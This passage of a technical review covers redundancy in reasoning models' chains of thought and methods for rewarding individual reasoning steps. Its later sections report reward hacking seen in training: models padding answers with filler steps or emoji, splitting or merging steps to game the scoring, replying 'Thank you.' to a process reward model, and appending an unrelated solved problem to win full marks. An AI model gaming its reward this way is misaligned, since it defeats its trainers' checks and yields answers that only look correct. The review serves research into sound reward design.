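| DeepSeek-R1 | MATH-500 | 21.3 | 69.0% | 58.2% |
| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 23.0 | 92.5% | 59.7% |
| QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 46.1 | 91.0% | 60.2% |
| R1-Distill-7B | GSM8K | 5.5 | 67.5% | 34.1% |
| R1-Distill-7B | MATH-500 | 32.4 | 61.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | GSM8K | 16.4 | 90.6% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | MATH-500 | 61.6 | 90.9% | 31.0% |

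Redundancy exceeded 60% in all eight conditions when the model read its own chain. In six of them, the median chain needed only its first step.

The researchers never tested a prefix of zero steps, so a critical point of 1 doesn't show that the first step helped. A model that could answer from the question alone would have the same critical point. GSM8K and MATH are old public datasets, and some of the models may remember the answers. Qwen3 needed far less of the same text than GPT-4o-mini, which fits this explanation. The researchers themselves suggest that Qwen3 is unusually good at reading text in its own style.

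The percentage also depends on how long the chain is. On GSM8K, R1-Distill-7B needed an average of 1.5 steps and Qwen3 needed 1.1, a small difference. But the measure always counts at least one step as necessary, so the highest possible score is 82% for a 5.5-step chain and 94% for a 16.4-step chain.

In a second test, the researchers deleted one step at a time. On MATH-500, only 80 of 8,507 deletions changed the answer. But this test leaves the end of the chain in place, where the model usually states its result. For QwQ-32B, the last 5% of the chain was enough to recover the answer every time. Also, if two steps state the same essential fact, deleting just one won't change the answer, even though the model needs one of them.

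### Checks look redundant in hindsight

The truncation measure uses only correct chains and checks each shortened version against the answer key. A model can't do either while it is reasoning, because it has no answer key.

Suppose a model solves 100 problems and checks every answer. It is right the first time on 90, and the checks fix eight of the ten mistakes, so 98 chains end correctly. In 90 of those 98, the model already had the right answer before the check, so the check counts as redundant. If training removed all the checks, accuracy would fall from 98% to 90%.

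The redundancy is hard to exploit because it is difficult to tell where to stop. The researchers tried cutting DeepSeek-R1's MATH-500 chains as soon as two consecutive steps ended with the same number. This removed 68% of the words but lowered accuracy from 72.5% to 32.5%, because R1 often restates an intermediate number before the final calculation.

### Why answer-only rewards tolerate length

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* also offers a theorem to explain why models write so much. In its simplified model of reasoning, a policy chooses at each step to advance, idle or stop. Each attempt to advance succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the problem needs $K$ successes. Idle steps, such as restatements and checks, contribute nothing. If the chain stops after $T$ steps, the training objective is:

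$$J_\lambda = P(\text{at least } K \text{ successes}) - \lambda\, E[T]$$

An answer-only reward sets $\lambda$ to zero, so the policy is not penalised for length. According to the theorem, no policy with a finite expected length is then optimal. In the proof, any such policy has some chance of stopping too early, whereas a policy that keeps trying until it has $K$ successes always solves the problem.

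The theorem is false as stated, and the policy in its own proof is a counterexample. That policy advances until it has $K$ successes and then stops, so it always earns the full reward. It needs $K/p$ attempts on average, which is four when $K = 2$ and $p = 0.5$. The mistake is treating the number of successes as binomial, which is right only if the decision to stop doesn't depend on which attempts succeeded.

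The theorem does hold for a policy that can't detect whether its attempts have worked, because each further attempt slightly raises its chance of success. Real models are probably somewhere in between, since they detect correct answers only some of the time. The simplified model also assumes that further reasoning can't spoil a correct answer and that length is unlimited.

An answer-only reward doesn't penalise unnecessary steps, but it doesn't require them either. Once a reasoning chain contains every step it needs, adding 100 idle steps leaves the reward unchanged.

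Training on answers can even shorten reasoning chains. In *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward*, Yue, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained R1-Distill-1.5B without step rewards or a length penalty, and its average response fell from 4,960 to 3,968 tokens on MATH-500 and from 12,605 to 11,111 on the AIME 2024 competition problems. They attribute this to a small reward for correct formatting. The 8,192-token limit during training may also have helped, because a chain that exceeded it would rarely have produced an answer to reward.

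### Penalising total length

The simplest remedy is to make long responses earn less. Nie, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ATTNPO*, build on a penalty by Daman Arora and Andrea Zanette that compares a correct response's length $L$ with the lengths of the other correct responses to the same question:

$$r = 1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{L - \text{mean}}{\text{std}}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. A wrong response scores zero, however short it is.

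This penalty gives every step in a response the same advantage. Suppose a GRPO group contains only two responses to the pen problem, both correct, one with four steps and one with two. The short response gets +1 and the long one gets −1, so the long response's correct division gets −1 along with its restatement. If both responses word the division identically, the two signals for it roughly cancel and only the surplus steps become less likely, but long chains rarely match this closely.

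PSPO* (2024) was an early attempt to reward reasoning chains of suitable length by taking the number of steps into account when scoring them. But the number of steps doesn't indicate which ones to remove, and newer methods use the model's own behaviour to try to identify them.

### Measuring a step's contribution

Yue and colleagues' verifiable stepwise reward mechanism (VSRM) estimates how much each step changes the success rate. It cuts the chain after step $i$, has the model write five answers, and records the share that are right, $a_i$. The step's reward is the change:

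$$d_i = a_i - a_{i-1}$$

Many steps cause no change, which leaves the policy little to learn from. When step $i$ causes no change, VSRM looks up to four steps ahead for the next one. If that change comes $q$ steps later, step $i$ receives a discounted reward of $0.7^q\, d_{i+q}$.

SWAP, by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, doesn't need the extra answers. It reads off the probability that the model assigns to the known correct answer after each step. With $\ell_k$ for the average log-probability per token of that answer, the step's information gain is its improvement on the best earlier value:

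$$\Delta_k = \max\left(0,\ \ell_k - \max_{j<k} \ell_j\right)$$

SWAP then adds a length penalty. The target length is the median among the group's correct responses. A response that exceeds it receives a total penalty $P$, with steps that gained little bearing more of it:

$$P = \lambda\,\frac{L - L_{\text{target}}}{L_{\text{target}}}, \qquad w_k \propto e^{-(\ell_k - \ell_{k-1})/\tau}, \qquad r_k = \Delta_k - P\,w_k$$

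The weights $w_k$ add up to 1, and $\tau$ controls how unevenly SWAP divides the penalty.

Suppose the probability of the right answer is 0.2 before the model starts reasoning, then 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 after the first, second and third steps. The answer is a single token, the response is 50% over the target length, and $\lambda$ and $\tau$ are both 1.

| Step | Probability afterwards | Change in probability | VSRM reward with look-ahead | SWAP information gain | SWAP reward after penalty |
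|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.3 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.28 | 0 | −0.26 |
| 3 | 0.9 | +0.4 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.45 |

Step 2 adds nothing by either measure, and SWAP gives it the only negative reward. VSRM gives it a reward of 0.28, 70% of the next step's gain.

SWAP may still fail to discourage step 2, despite its negative reward. SWAP standardises the step rewards, adds them up from each step to the end of the response, multiplies the total by 0.3 and adds the usual advantage for a correct answer. If we standardise with this response's own mean and standard deviation, step 2's total is −1.08, which becomes about −0.32 after multiplying. When half the group's responses are correct, the answer adds +1, so step 2 still gets +0.68 and becomes more likely. It becomes less likely only when more than about 90% of the responses are correct. Like FaithRL's penalty for close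 repeats, SWAP's penalty has most effect on questions the model already usually answers correctly.

VSRM's step rewards are noisy. Suppose a useless step leaves the true success rate at 0.5. Five answers sampled before the step and five sampled after it will still contain different numbers of right answers about 75% of the time, giving the step a reward or penalty of at least 0.2 by chance. These errors average out over many steps, but the policy needs more training data as a result.

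### A step can gain nothing and still be needed

A zero gain can come from a preparatory step as well as from a repetition. Suppose pens cost 3 for £2, pads cost 4 for £5, and the question asks for the price of 12 pens and 8 pads. A model might write:

1. The 12 pens cost £8.
2. Eight pads make two packs of four.
3. Two packs cost £10, so the total is £18.

The probabilities could be the same as before: 0.2 at the start, then 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. Knowing the number of packs doesn't yet help the model guess the total, but step 3 depends on it. In another chain, step 2 might just be "So the pens come to £8 altogether", which wouldn't raise the probability either.

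To tell these cases apart, a developer would need to delete step 2 and check the probability after step 3. If it still reaches 0.9, step 2 was unnecessary. If it stays near 0.5, the model needed step 2. VSRM and SWAP don't make this comparison because they only extend the chain one step at a time, so VSRM gives both versions of step 2 a reward of 0.28 and SWAP gives both −0.26. VSRM's look-ahead avoids penalising preparation but rewards some repetition, while SWAP avoids rewarding repetition but penalises some preparation.

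Most steps gain little, so how a method treats them matters. Li and colleagues found that only 4% of steps in their model's responses had a gain above 0.5. In Yue and colleagues' tests, VSRM's look-ahead helped overall. On MATH-500, R1-Distill-1.5B used 2,400 tokens and scored 82.2% with it, compared with 2,990 tokens and 81.1% without it.

### Repetition and text after the answer

Zhen, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Overthinking*, split the chain where the model first states the correct answer. Before that point, they look for repetition by comparing neighbouring passages' embeddings. The average similarity is $s$, and a high value suggests that the chain is making little progress. Everything after the first correct answer counts as surplus. A correct response earns:

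$$R = \frac{1}{1 + e^{20(s - 0.7)}} \times \frac{\text{tokens up to the first correct answer}}{\text{total tokens}}$$

Consecutive steps in a coherent argument have to resemble each other somewhat, so the first factor stays close to 1 for moderate similarity and falls steeply around 0.7. On MATH-500, the untrained R1-Distill-1.5B averaged a similarity of 0.775 and wrote 55% of its text after the answer. A response with those figures would score about 0.08. After training, the averages were 0.51 and 8%, which would score about 0.90.

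This method locates two kinds of redundancy, but it isn't process supervision in the strict sense because it combines both measurements into one reward for the whole response. A necessary step is therefore penalised along with the repetition around it. Similarity is also a rough guide to progress. "Four groups cost £8" and "five groups cost £10" are similar but separate results, while the wording of a circular argument may change with each repetition. Zhen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can miss such cycles and that some subjects need repetitive language to be precise.

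The split helps test the worry about checks. Zhen and colleagues started with DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small model that had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning, and first penalised only the text after the answer. That text fell to 9% of the response, and accuracy on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024 hardly changed. When they added the similarity penalty, accuracy fell as similarity did, with the largest drop on AIME.

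The after-answer penalty doesn't count a check that repairs a mistake as surplus, because the check comes before the first correct answer. Training could still have taught the model to stop checking altogether, but accuracy stayed stable, which suggests that it did little harm of this kind. It is harder to tell how much removing repetition hurt accuracy, because the second penalty always followed the first and came with more training. When the after-answer penalty was used alone, responses also grew longer again, because the model can reduce the share of text after the answer by writing more before it.

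### Attention

ATTNPO estimates a step's importance from the model's attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier text as it writes. Reasoning models usually write a short final solution after their working. If a step in the working receives little attention from that solution, ATTNPO treats it as redundant. For a step $s_k$ and a final solution $F$, the score is:

$$S_k = \frac{1}{|s_k|} \sum_{m \in F} \sum_{n \in s_k} a_{m \to n}$$

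where $a_{m \to n}$ is the attention from token $m$ in the solution to token $n$ in the step.

A transformer has many attention heads, which calculate attention separately, and most don't help tell essential reasoning steps from redundant ones. To find the heads that do, Nie and colleagues had three commercial models label steps on 300 fairly easy questions, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. The best head in R1-Distill-1.5B scored an essential step above a redundant one 95% of the time. The 95% figure probably overstates the head's reliability on harder problems, because the researchers left out disputed steps and picked the best head using the same data.

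In a check on AIME 2024, deleting the lowest-scoring 30% of steps had little effect on whether the model could finish correctly, while deleting the highest-scoring 30% made a correct finish less likely.

During training, ATTNPO starts with Arora and Zanette's length penalty and adjusts each step's advantage in correct responses. The threshold for this adjustment is the average attention per token, which ATTNPO lowers for questions the model often gets wrong.

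| Response's advantage | Step's attention | What happens to the step's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Below the threshold | Shrinks |
| Positive | Above the threshold | Stays the same |
| Negative | Below the threshold | Stays the same |
| Negative | Above the threshold | Becomes zero |

A redundant step in a favoured response therefore still becomes more likely, but by a smaller amount. Redundant steps become less likely only when the whole response has a negative advantage.

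It is unclear whether the method delays the shrinking on harder problems. Nie and colleagues say that it does, but their formula starts the shrinking once the fraction of training completed exceeds the share of correct responses. A question that the model answers correctly 10% of the time would reach that point after a tenth of training, and an easy one much later.

### Savings compared with a total-length penalty

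All four studies trained R1-Distill-1.5B, so their results can be roughly compared. Each figure is an average over that study's sets of maths problems. VSRM's figures are for the version trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In SWAP's row, the comparison keeps the information-gain reward but spreads the length penalty evenly over all the steps. The other three rows use Arora and Zanette's penalty.

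| Method | Untrained model: accuracy, tokens | Length-penalty comparison: accuracy, tokens | Targeted method: accuracy, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSRM | 45.7%, 9,127 | 46.2%, 5,765 | 46.2%, 4,502 |
| SWAP | 47.7%, 9,775 | 53.4%, 4,676 | 53.4%, 3,486 |
| Zhen and colleagues | 64.9%, 4,595 | 64.1%, 2,961 | 67.6%, 2,698 |
| ATTNPO | 54.5%, 8,005 | 62.2%, 4,046 | 61.8%, 3,114 |

VSRM, SWAP and ATTNPO used 22%, 25% and 23% fewer tokens than the methods they were compared with, with almost no difference in accuracy. Zhen and colleagues' method used only 9% fewer tokens but scored 3.5 points higher, largely because of its results on AIME.

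The accuracy gains over the untrained model come mostly from reinforcement learning on maths problems and less from removing steps. ATTNPO gained 7.3 points, slightly less than the 7.7 points gained with the length penalty alone. SWAP gained 5.7 points, but a version with no length penalty gained 4.8 and cut the average response from 9,775 to 5,726 tokens.

SWAP compares more favourably with a version in which Li and colleagues dropped the step rewards and applied the length penalty only to the final reward. That version averaged 48.6% accuracy with 4,251 tokens, while SWAP was 4.8 points more accurate and used fewer tokens. Since spreading the penalty evenly matched SWAP's accuracy, the information-gain reward probably accounts for most of the accuracy gain, and the uneven penalty mainly for the shorter responses.

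With the larger R1-Distill-7B, the methods shortened responses by similar amounts but improved accuracy less. SWAP cut response length by 51% and raised accuracy from 64.2% to 66.8%. VSRM cut length by 43% and left accuracy almost unchanged at 59.9%. Zhen and colleagues cut length by 40%. Average accuracy also changed little in their work, although accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 91.2% to 89.8%.

Token counts alone can't show whether the removed text was redundant. Yue and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 look for overthinking in 500 MATH-500 responses before and after VSRM training. It flagged 312 responses from the original R1-Distill-1.5B and 126 from the trained version. They call this a rough statistic because R1 didn't identify every ineffective step, but the fall is large enough to suggest that VSRM removed a good deal of repetition.

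### Where one step ends and the next begins

In the worked example, step 2 has no gain only because the chain is split before and after it. If steps 2 and 3 formed one step, the gains would be 0.3 and 0.4, and no step would look redundant. Splitting step 3 could create another step with no gain.

SWAP usually cuts a chain into blocks of about 350 tokens, so the whole pen chain would fit in one block and the restatement would not receive its own penalty. VSRM cuts at words such as "so" and "wait", but it skips the first 200 tokens and keeps its cuts at least 100 tokens apart. Both can reduce long detours but are poorly suited to removing a single repeated sentence.

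Reducing SWAP's block size to 150 tokens shortened its MATH-500 responses from 1,597 to 1,353 tokens but lowered accuracy from 86.5% to 83.6%, possibly because short blocks are more likely to contain preparation without the result it leads to. Larger blocks hide redundant text among useful text. With 650-token blocks, AIME 2024 responses grew from 4,915 to 7,658 tokens, and accuracy fell from 33.9% to 29.0%.

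The truncation measure also depends on how the reasoning is divided into steps. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* reports that raising the minimum step length from 6 to 24 words barely changed DeepSeek-R1's redundancy on MATH-500. But all four results in that check are close to 76%, while the main result for the same condition is 69.0%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the check is weak evidence that the main figure is robust.

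### Do the savings hold on hard problems?

They generally shrink, but remain substantial. These are the results for R1-Distill-1.5B:

| Method | Tokens saved, GSM8K | Tokens saved, MATH-500 | Tokens saved, AIME 2024 | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSRM | – | 52% | 44% | 28.8% → 29.2% |
| SWAP | – | 67% | 61% | 26.7% → 33.9% |
| Zhen and colleagues | 67% | 58% | 30% | 28.5% → 34.0% |
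| ATTNPO | 64% | 76% | 54% | 28.1% → 37.7% |

Sampling many answers to each of the 30 AIME problems makes the score for those 30 more precise, but it doesn't show how well the result would carry over to other hard problems.

The truncation study found the same pattern in models that had not yet been trained to reduce redundancy. Redundancy fell from 71.5% on the easiest level of MATH-500 to 58.9% on the hardest for DeepSeek-R1, and from 73.1% to 46.1% for R1-Distill-7B. The study leaves out problems that a model got wrong, so it probably misses many of the cases where longer reasoning mattered most.

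Steering a model as it writes, without retraining it, also saves fewer tokens on hard problems. *SAT* (Huang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses a small PRM to estimate the difficulty of each step, then prompts the model to think faster or slower. With Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, this cut token use by about 60% on GSM8K but only 15% to 25% on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, with no loss of accuracy on AIME.

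Accuracy on harder problems is also more sensitive to the size of the penalty. When Li and colleagues raised the weight on SWAP's step rewards above about 0.4, accuracy fell sharply on AIME, while the easier sets were less affected. A fixed penalty on every step shortened the average AIME 2024 response to 3,264 tokens, but accuracy fell to 25.2%, below the untrained model's 26.7%.

Responses shrink less when a model already reasons more briefly. VSRM shortened DeepScaleR-1.5B's responses by only 28% on average, about half the reduction it achieved on R1-Distill-1.5B, and accuracy fell slightly, from 53.5% to 53.2%. The large reductions on R1-Distill models may therefore be a poor guide to what newer models would gain.

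### Are the comparisons fair?

Comparisons between papers are unreliable even when the model and method are the same. Zhen and colleagues report an AIME 2024 accuracy of 28.5% for Arora and Zanette's penalty on R1-Distill-1.5B, while Yue and colleagues report 29.2% and Nie and colleagues report 37.3%. That range is wider than most of the differences between methods.

The untrained model's results vary too. On OlympiadBench it scores 35.1% in the SWAP study, 43.1% in VSRM and 49.3% in ATTNPO. Different limits on response length may explain some of the variation. The limits were 32,768 tokens for SWAP, 20,000 for VSRM and 16,000 for Zhen and colleagues, who also left the final answer statement out of their token counts.

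Comparisons within a paper avoid most of these problems, but they usually test the length penalty at only one strength. A stronger penalty might have saved as many tokens as the targeted method, perhaps with some loss of accuracy. To find out, researchers would need to vary the strength of both and compare accuracy at equal lengths. Li and colleagues plot SWAP against published length-control methods at several lengths, and SWAP does better, but those methods also differ from SWAP in ways other than where they apply the penalty.

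Which method ranks first can also depend on the summary score. Zhen and colleagues rank methods by a score that combines relative changes in length and accuracy, and their method comes first on R1-Distill-7B. But Laser-DE, which sets target lengths according to difficulty, averages 79.4% accuracy with 2,367 tokens, while their method averages 78.0% with 2,181. A user who would accept 9% more tokens for 1.4 points of accuracy would prefer Laser-DE.

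Accuracy and token counts also can't show whether a shortened chain still gives a complete argument. SWAP's information gain could even favour an incomplete one, because the sentence "The pens cost £8" greatly raises the probability of £8 whether or not the chain includes the division that justifies it. A Miracle Step could therefore receive a large gain even though the working it replaced might have received none.

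## How do models exploit step rewards?

Models exploit step rewards mainly by changing how many steps they write. Whether they add or remove steps depends on how the developer combines the step scores. Adding the scores encourages filler, averaging them encourages models to split their work into trivial steps, and some ways of subtracting a baseline encourage them to write everything as a single step. Using the lowest score avoids much of this, but in the longest experiments it had to be combined with answer checks.

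### Sum, average and minimum

Suppose a PRM gives each true step +1 and each false one −1. The first three steps of the pen chain (the division, the restatement and the surcharge) then score +1, +1 and −1. The table shows how the combined score changes if the model adds three more restatements, each scoring +1.

| Rule | Original three steps | With three filler steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 4 |
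| Average | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Minimum | −1 | −1 |

When step rewards are summed or averaged, the model can offset the penalty on a bad step by adding filler steps that score well, without removing the bad step. Using the minimum step reward neither rewards nor discourages this filler, because the lowest score stays the same.

Rahman and colleagues tested a reward that includes an average. If the PRM marks $k$ of a solution's $n$ steps correct and gives the whole solution a verdict $y$ of 1 or 0, the reward is:

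$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

A solution that passes with one wrong step in five gets a reward of 0.92, and one that passes with one wrong step in ten gets 0.96. GRPO can magnify this small difference because it standardises rewards within each group. If half the responses in a group score 0.92 and half score 0.96, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if half had been wrong and half right.

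The filler raises the sum only because true steps score +1. If they scored 0, the sum would be −1 with or without the filler. If they scored slightly below zero, every extra step would lower the sum, and the model could gain by writing less.

### Filler under a sum

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, showed that summing step scores as a reward can go badly wrong. They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems, rewarding it for correct answers and for the sum of its step scores. The process reward model (PRM) that scored the steps was trained on rollout labels, which don't penalise restatements.

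The model learned to write long runs of pointless steps, some of them only a single word or an emoji. In one response about a number sequence, the PRM scored the first five steps between 0.93 and 0.98 and gave later steps such as "Step nothing" low scores of 0.12 to 0.20. The total still reached 146.42, because any score above zero raises a sum. A correct answer was worth 5 points in these experiments, the same as 25 filler steps at 0.2 each.

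The table shows accuracy on MATH for different rewards. Training lasted five passes through the data. For the versions that deteriorated, Gao and colleagues also give results from earlier passes.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 24.9% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% |
| Answers and summed step scores, first pass | 11.2% |
| Answers and standardised step scores, second pass | 29.7% |
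| Answers and standardised step scores, fifth pass | 12.4% |
| Answers and clipped step scores | 30.3% |
| Answers and differences between step scores | 30.7% |
| Answers, with clipping and differences combined | 31.4% |

Standardising the step scores, as *DeepSeekMath* does, only delayed the loss of accuracy. After two passes the model performed almost as well as the one trained on answers alone, but after five it was less than half as accurate.

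Clipping and differences are Gao and colleagues' own remedies. If $p_k$ is the PRM's score for step $k$ of a $K$-step solution, clipping subtracts a threshold $\eta$ and caps the result at zero:

$$r_k = \min(p_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

The other remedy rewards each step with the difference between its score and the next one's:

$$r_k = \begin{cases} p_k - p_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ p_k & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

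The final step gets no step reward because the answer reward already covers it. The four pen steps used earlier had PRM scores of 0.98, 0.97, 0.10 and 0.95. The next table adds three filler steps, each scoring 0.95, to the end of the chain.

| Rule | Total for the pen chain | Total with three filler steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 3.00 | 5.85 |
| Clipping, with a threshold of 0.9 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
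| Differences | 0.98 | 0.98 |

When the rewards are differences between step scores, they always add up to the first step's score. PPO credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step onwards, which equals the step's own score, so the division gets 0.98 and the surcharge gets 0.10. Using differences also prevents the problem in the GRPO example at the start of this report, where the correct step after the surcharge cancelled the surcharge's penalty.

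Clipping subtracts a fixed penalty from each step's reward and caps the result at zero. The cap is essential because, with a penalty of 0.5 and no cap, a filler step that scores 0.95 still gets a reward of 0.45. Gao and colleagues tested this by adding nonsense or repetition to reference solutions. The padded version could still get a higher reward under a fixed penalty per step, and also under length normalisation if the last sentence was repeated often enough.

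The remedies mostly stopped the PRM from doing harm and added little benefit beyond that. The combination beat answer-only training by less than one point on this model, although it also helped in nearly every other comparison across six models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters.

### Crediting the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the sum itself for PRMs' poor record in reinforcement learning, where DeepSeek had listed them among its unsuccessful attempts. Best-of-N often judges a solution by its lowest step score, so they do the same in training. Their method, PURE, finds the worst step $w$ and credits each step $t$ of an $n$-step response with:

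$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \ldots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

If true steps score +1 and false ones −1, PURE gives the four pen steps −1, −1, −1 and 0 before subtracting a baseline. Summing the rewards from each step onward would give them 2, 1, 0 and 1. PURE therefore penalises the surcharge, but it penalises the division equally, on the grounds that the earlier steps led the model to the bad one. It relies on other responses, in which the same division leads to a sound solution, to offset that penalty.

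In practice, PURE uses a soft version of the minimum, which multiplies each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

Lowering the temperature $T$ brings the total closer to the true minimum. Cheng and colleagues use $T = 0.1$, which gives the surcharge step almost all the weight in the pen chain.

In one training example from the PURE paper, a nine-step response starts with three steps of planning, then makes mistakes in the solution and gets the wrong answer. When rewards are summed, the planning steps receive credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six solution steps receive negative credit. The PRM scored two of those solution steps at 0.90 and 0.70, but the errors after them make their credit negative. Training on these credits makes the model more likely to plan and less likely to solve the problem. With PURE's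 rule, all nine steps become less likely, and the probability of the first wrong step falls the most.

Models trained on the sum of their step rewards learned to plan without solving. When asked for the value of a trigonometric expression, one wrote seven steps of advice on which identities to apply and never calculated anything. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with a sum collapsed at about training step 25, with or without answer checks on some of the problems. By step 80, average accuracy on five maths tests had fallen from 39.5% before training to around 30%. With PURE's rule, accuracy rose to 49.3% using PRM scores alone, about the same as the 48.3% from answer checks alone. It also took roughly 30% as many training steps as answer checks to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500.

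### Splitting and merging steps

A model can also change its reward by moving the boundaries between steps, without changing its argument. Rahman and colleagues found that their model divided simple operations into more and more steps under the reward with a 40% step average. It solved one problem about number bases in 19 steps at training step 80 and in 39 steps at training step 270. The longer solution includes separate steps for remarks such as "a number written in base *b* is a number in base *b*". Both solutions reach the right answer, so an accuracy test wouldn't distinguish them.

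Splitting also occurred under a rule that contains no average. Rahman and colleagues' "selective advantage" starts from the PRM's judgment of the whole solution, then sets the advantage to zero for wrong steps in successful solutions and for correct steps in failed ones. In a successful pen chain, the surcharge step would get zero advantage, while the restatement would keep its positive advantage. Without a separate penalty on the number of steps, solutions kept getting longer. The PRM judged long solutions poorly and marked few of their steps wrong, so the rule had little to correct.

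The opposite happened under a rule that divides each step's +1 or −1 by the number of steps, subtracts the average over all steps in the group, and adds up the results from each step to the end. Consider two fully correct solutions, one written as a single step and one as four:

| Solution | Reward of each step | Advantage of each step |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 1 | +2 |
| Four steps | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | −2, −1.5, −1, −0.5 |

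The five rewards have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Both solutions have the same total reward, but the rule subtracts the mean once from the short solution and four times from the long one. Rahman and colleagues' model accordingly began to put each entire solution inside a single pair of step markers.

One version of PURE, which subtracted an average step score from every step as a baseline, had the same fault. Its PRM recognised steps by the blank lines between them, so the model stopped writing blank lines. In one example, it wrote a long solution about an isosceles triangle as a single step, wrongly treated the triangle as right-angled, and answered √545 instead of 30. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by calculating the baseline over tokens and dividing by the maximum response length, a constant.

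The next table gives the average accuracy of Rahman and colleagues' designs on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Every design except the answer check uses a PRM that explains its judgement of each step.

| Reward | Accuracy | How the model exploited it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | 38% | – |
| Verdict on the whole solution | 41.1% | Appended other problems, until format checks prevented it |
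| 40% step average, 60% verdict | Lowest of the four PRM designs | Split steps |
| Selective advantage | 44.0% | Split steps, without a penalty on their number |
| 80% verdict, 20% step rewards divided by step count | 41.2% | Merged steps, without a penalty |

Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so selective advantage's three-point lead is weak evidence that it is better. But the design with the largest explicit step reward did worst, so using more information about individual steps doesn't guarantee a better result.

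### Replies that avoid the problem

Some models stopped solving the problem. When Cheng and colleagues trained with PRM scores alone, reward hacking appeared at training step 270 even with the minimum rule. The PRM's reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to write nothing.

Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the PRM scoring each step without access to what follows. A polite remark at the start of a solution is harmless, but the PRM cannot detect when no solution comes after it. They consider this failure inevitable when a PRM of this kind is the only source of reward.

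The minimum rule probably makes it more attractive to reply with a single safe sentence. Each extra step is another chance for a false alarm, so a full solution is more likely to contain a low-scoring step. The rule removes the reward for filler, but it can also encourage a model to say too little.

Rahman and colleagues observed a different exploit. When they asked for the length of a woman's walk in minutes, the model gave her speed, 2.5, as its answer, then added an unrelated matrix multiplication and solved it correctly. The right answer was 204, but their reward model scored the response as a whole and gave it 1.0. With two of their reward models, this trick raised the training reward to its maximum within 50 to 100 steps, while accuracy on the maths tests fell almost to zero. They remedied this with a format check that allows one answer and no text after it.

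### Do answer checks prevent hacking?

Checking final answers helps, but it doesn't make a bad step-reward rule safe. Gao and colleagues rewarded correct answers on every problem, but their model still filled its responses with nonsense when step rewards were summed. The collapse at training step 25 in PURE also occurred in a version with answer checks.

Cheng and colleagues combined the minimum rule with answer checks on about 800 of their 8,000 training problems, and used PRM scores on all 8,000. Training was about as stable as with answer checks on every problem. A model that replies "Thank you." can still get a high PRM score, but it gets no reward for the answer on problems that have a check.

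This combination also had the highest average accuracy, 53.3% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, against 48.3% for answer checks alone. Nearly all of that lead came from one small test, AMC23, where the combination scored 82.5% against 60.0%. On the other four tests, it averaged 46.0% against 45.3%. On the two other base models, the combination led by 3.8 and 2.7 points overall, and the lead was spread more evenly across the tests.

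A later experiment showed that answer checks can't stop every exploit. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the same combination but doubled the PRM's rewards. For the first 360 steps, all the repetitive responses had wrong answers. At step 361, the model began to produce long, highly repetitive responses that the answer checker accepted, and training had collapsed by step 365.

These responses show the limits of both rewards. The checker gave full marks because the answer was right, and repeating true sentences doesn't lower the minimum step score. The PRM was also poorly equipped to detect the repetition. It scored 70.2 on PRMBench's categories for false steps but only 52.2 on those for redundancy and circular logic.

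Cheng and colleagues tried withholding the answer reward from responses in which a program found repeated strings of text. The model then repeated itself in different words, which the program couldn't detect. FaithRL penalises sentences with similar meanings, which addresses this kind of filler more directly.

### Conditional rewards

In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) try to make filler unprofitable without answer checks. Their method is conditional reward modelling (CRM). For each step, a model estimates $h_t$, the probability that this step makes the right answer unreachable, given that no earlier step has done so. The step's reward is:

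$$r_t = \log(1 - h_t)$$

Adding these rewards gives the logarithm of a product:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = \log \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - h_t)$$

The product is the estimated probability that the solution ends correctly. If $1 - h_t$ is 0.98, 0.97, 0.10 and 0.95 for the four pen steps, the rewards are −0.02, −0.03, −2.30 and −0.05, which total −2.40. No reward can be above zero, so an extra step can never raise the total. Three more filler steps at 0.95 each would lower it to −2.56.

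Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with CRM, with an ordinary PRM, and with PQM, a reward model that learns to rank steps. Under the ordinary PRM and PQM, rewards rose quickly while responses filled with repeated phrases and accuracy fell. Training with CRM avoided this. The table gives the averages for the six maths tests they report.

| Method | Without answer checks | With answer checks |
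|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9% | – |
| PQM | 36.6% | – |
| PURE | 42.2% | 46.7% |
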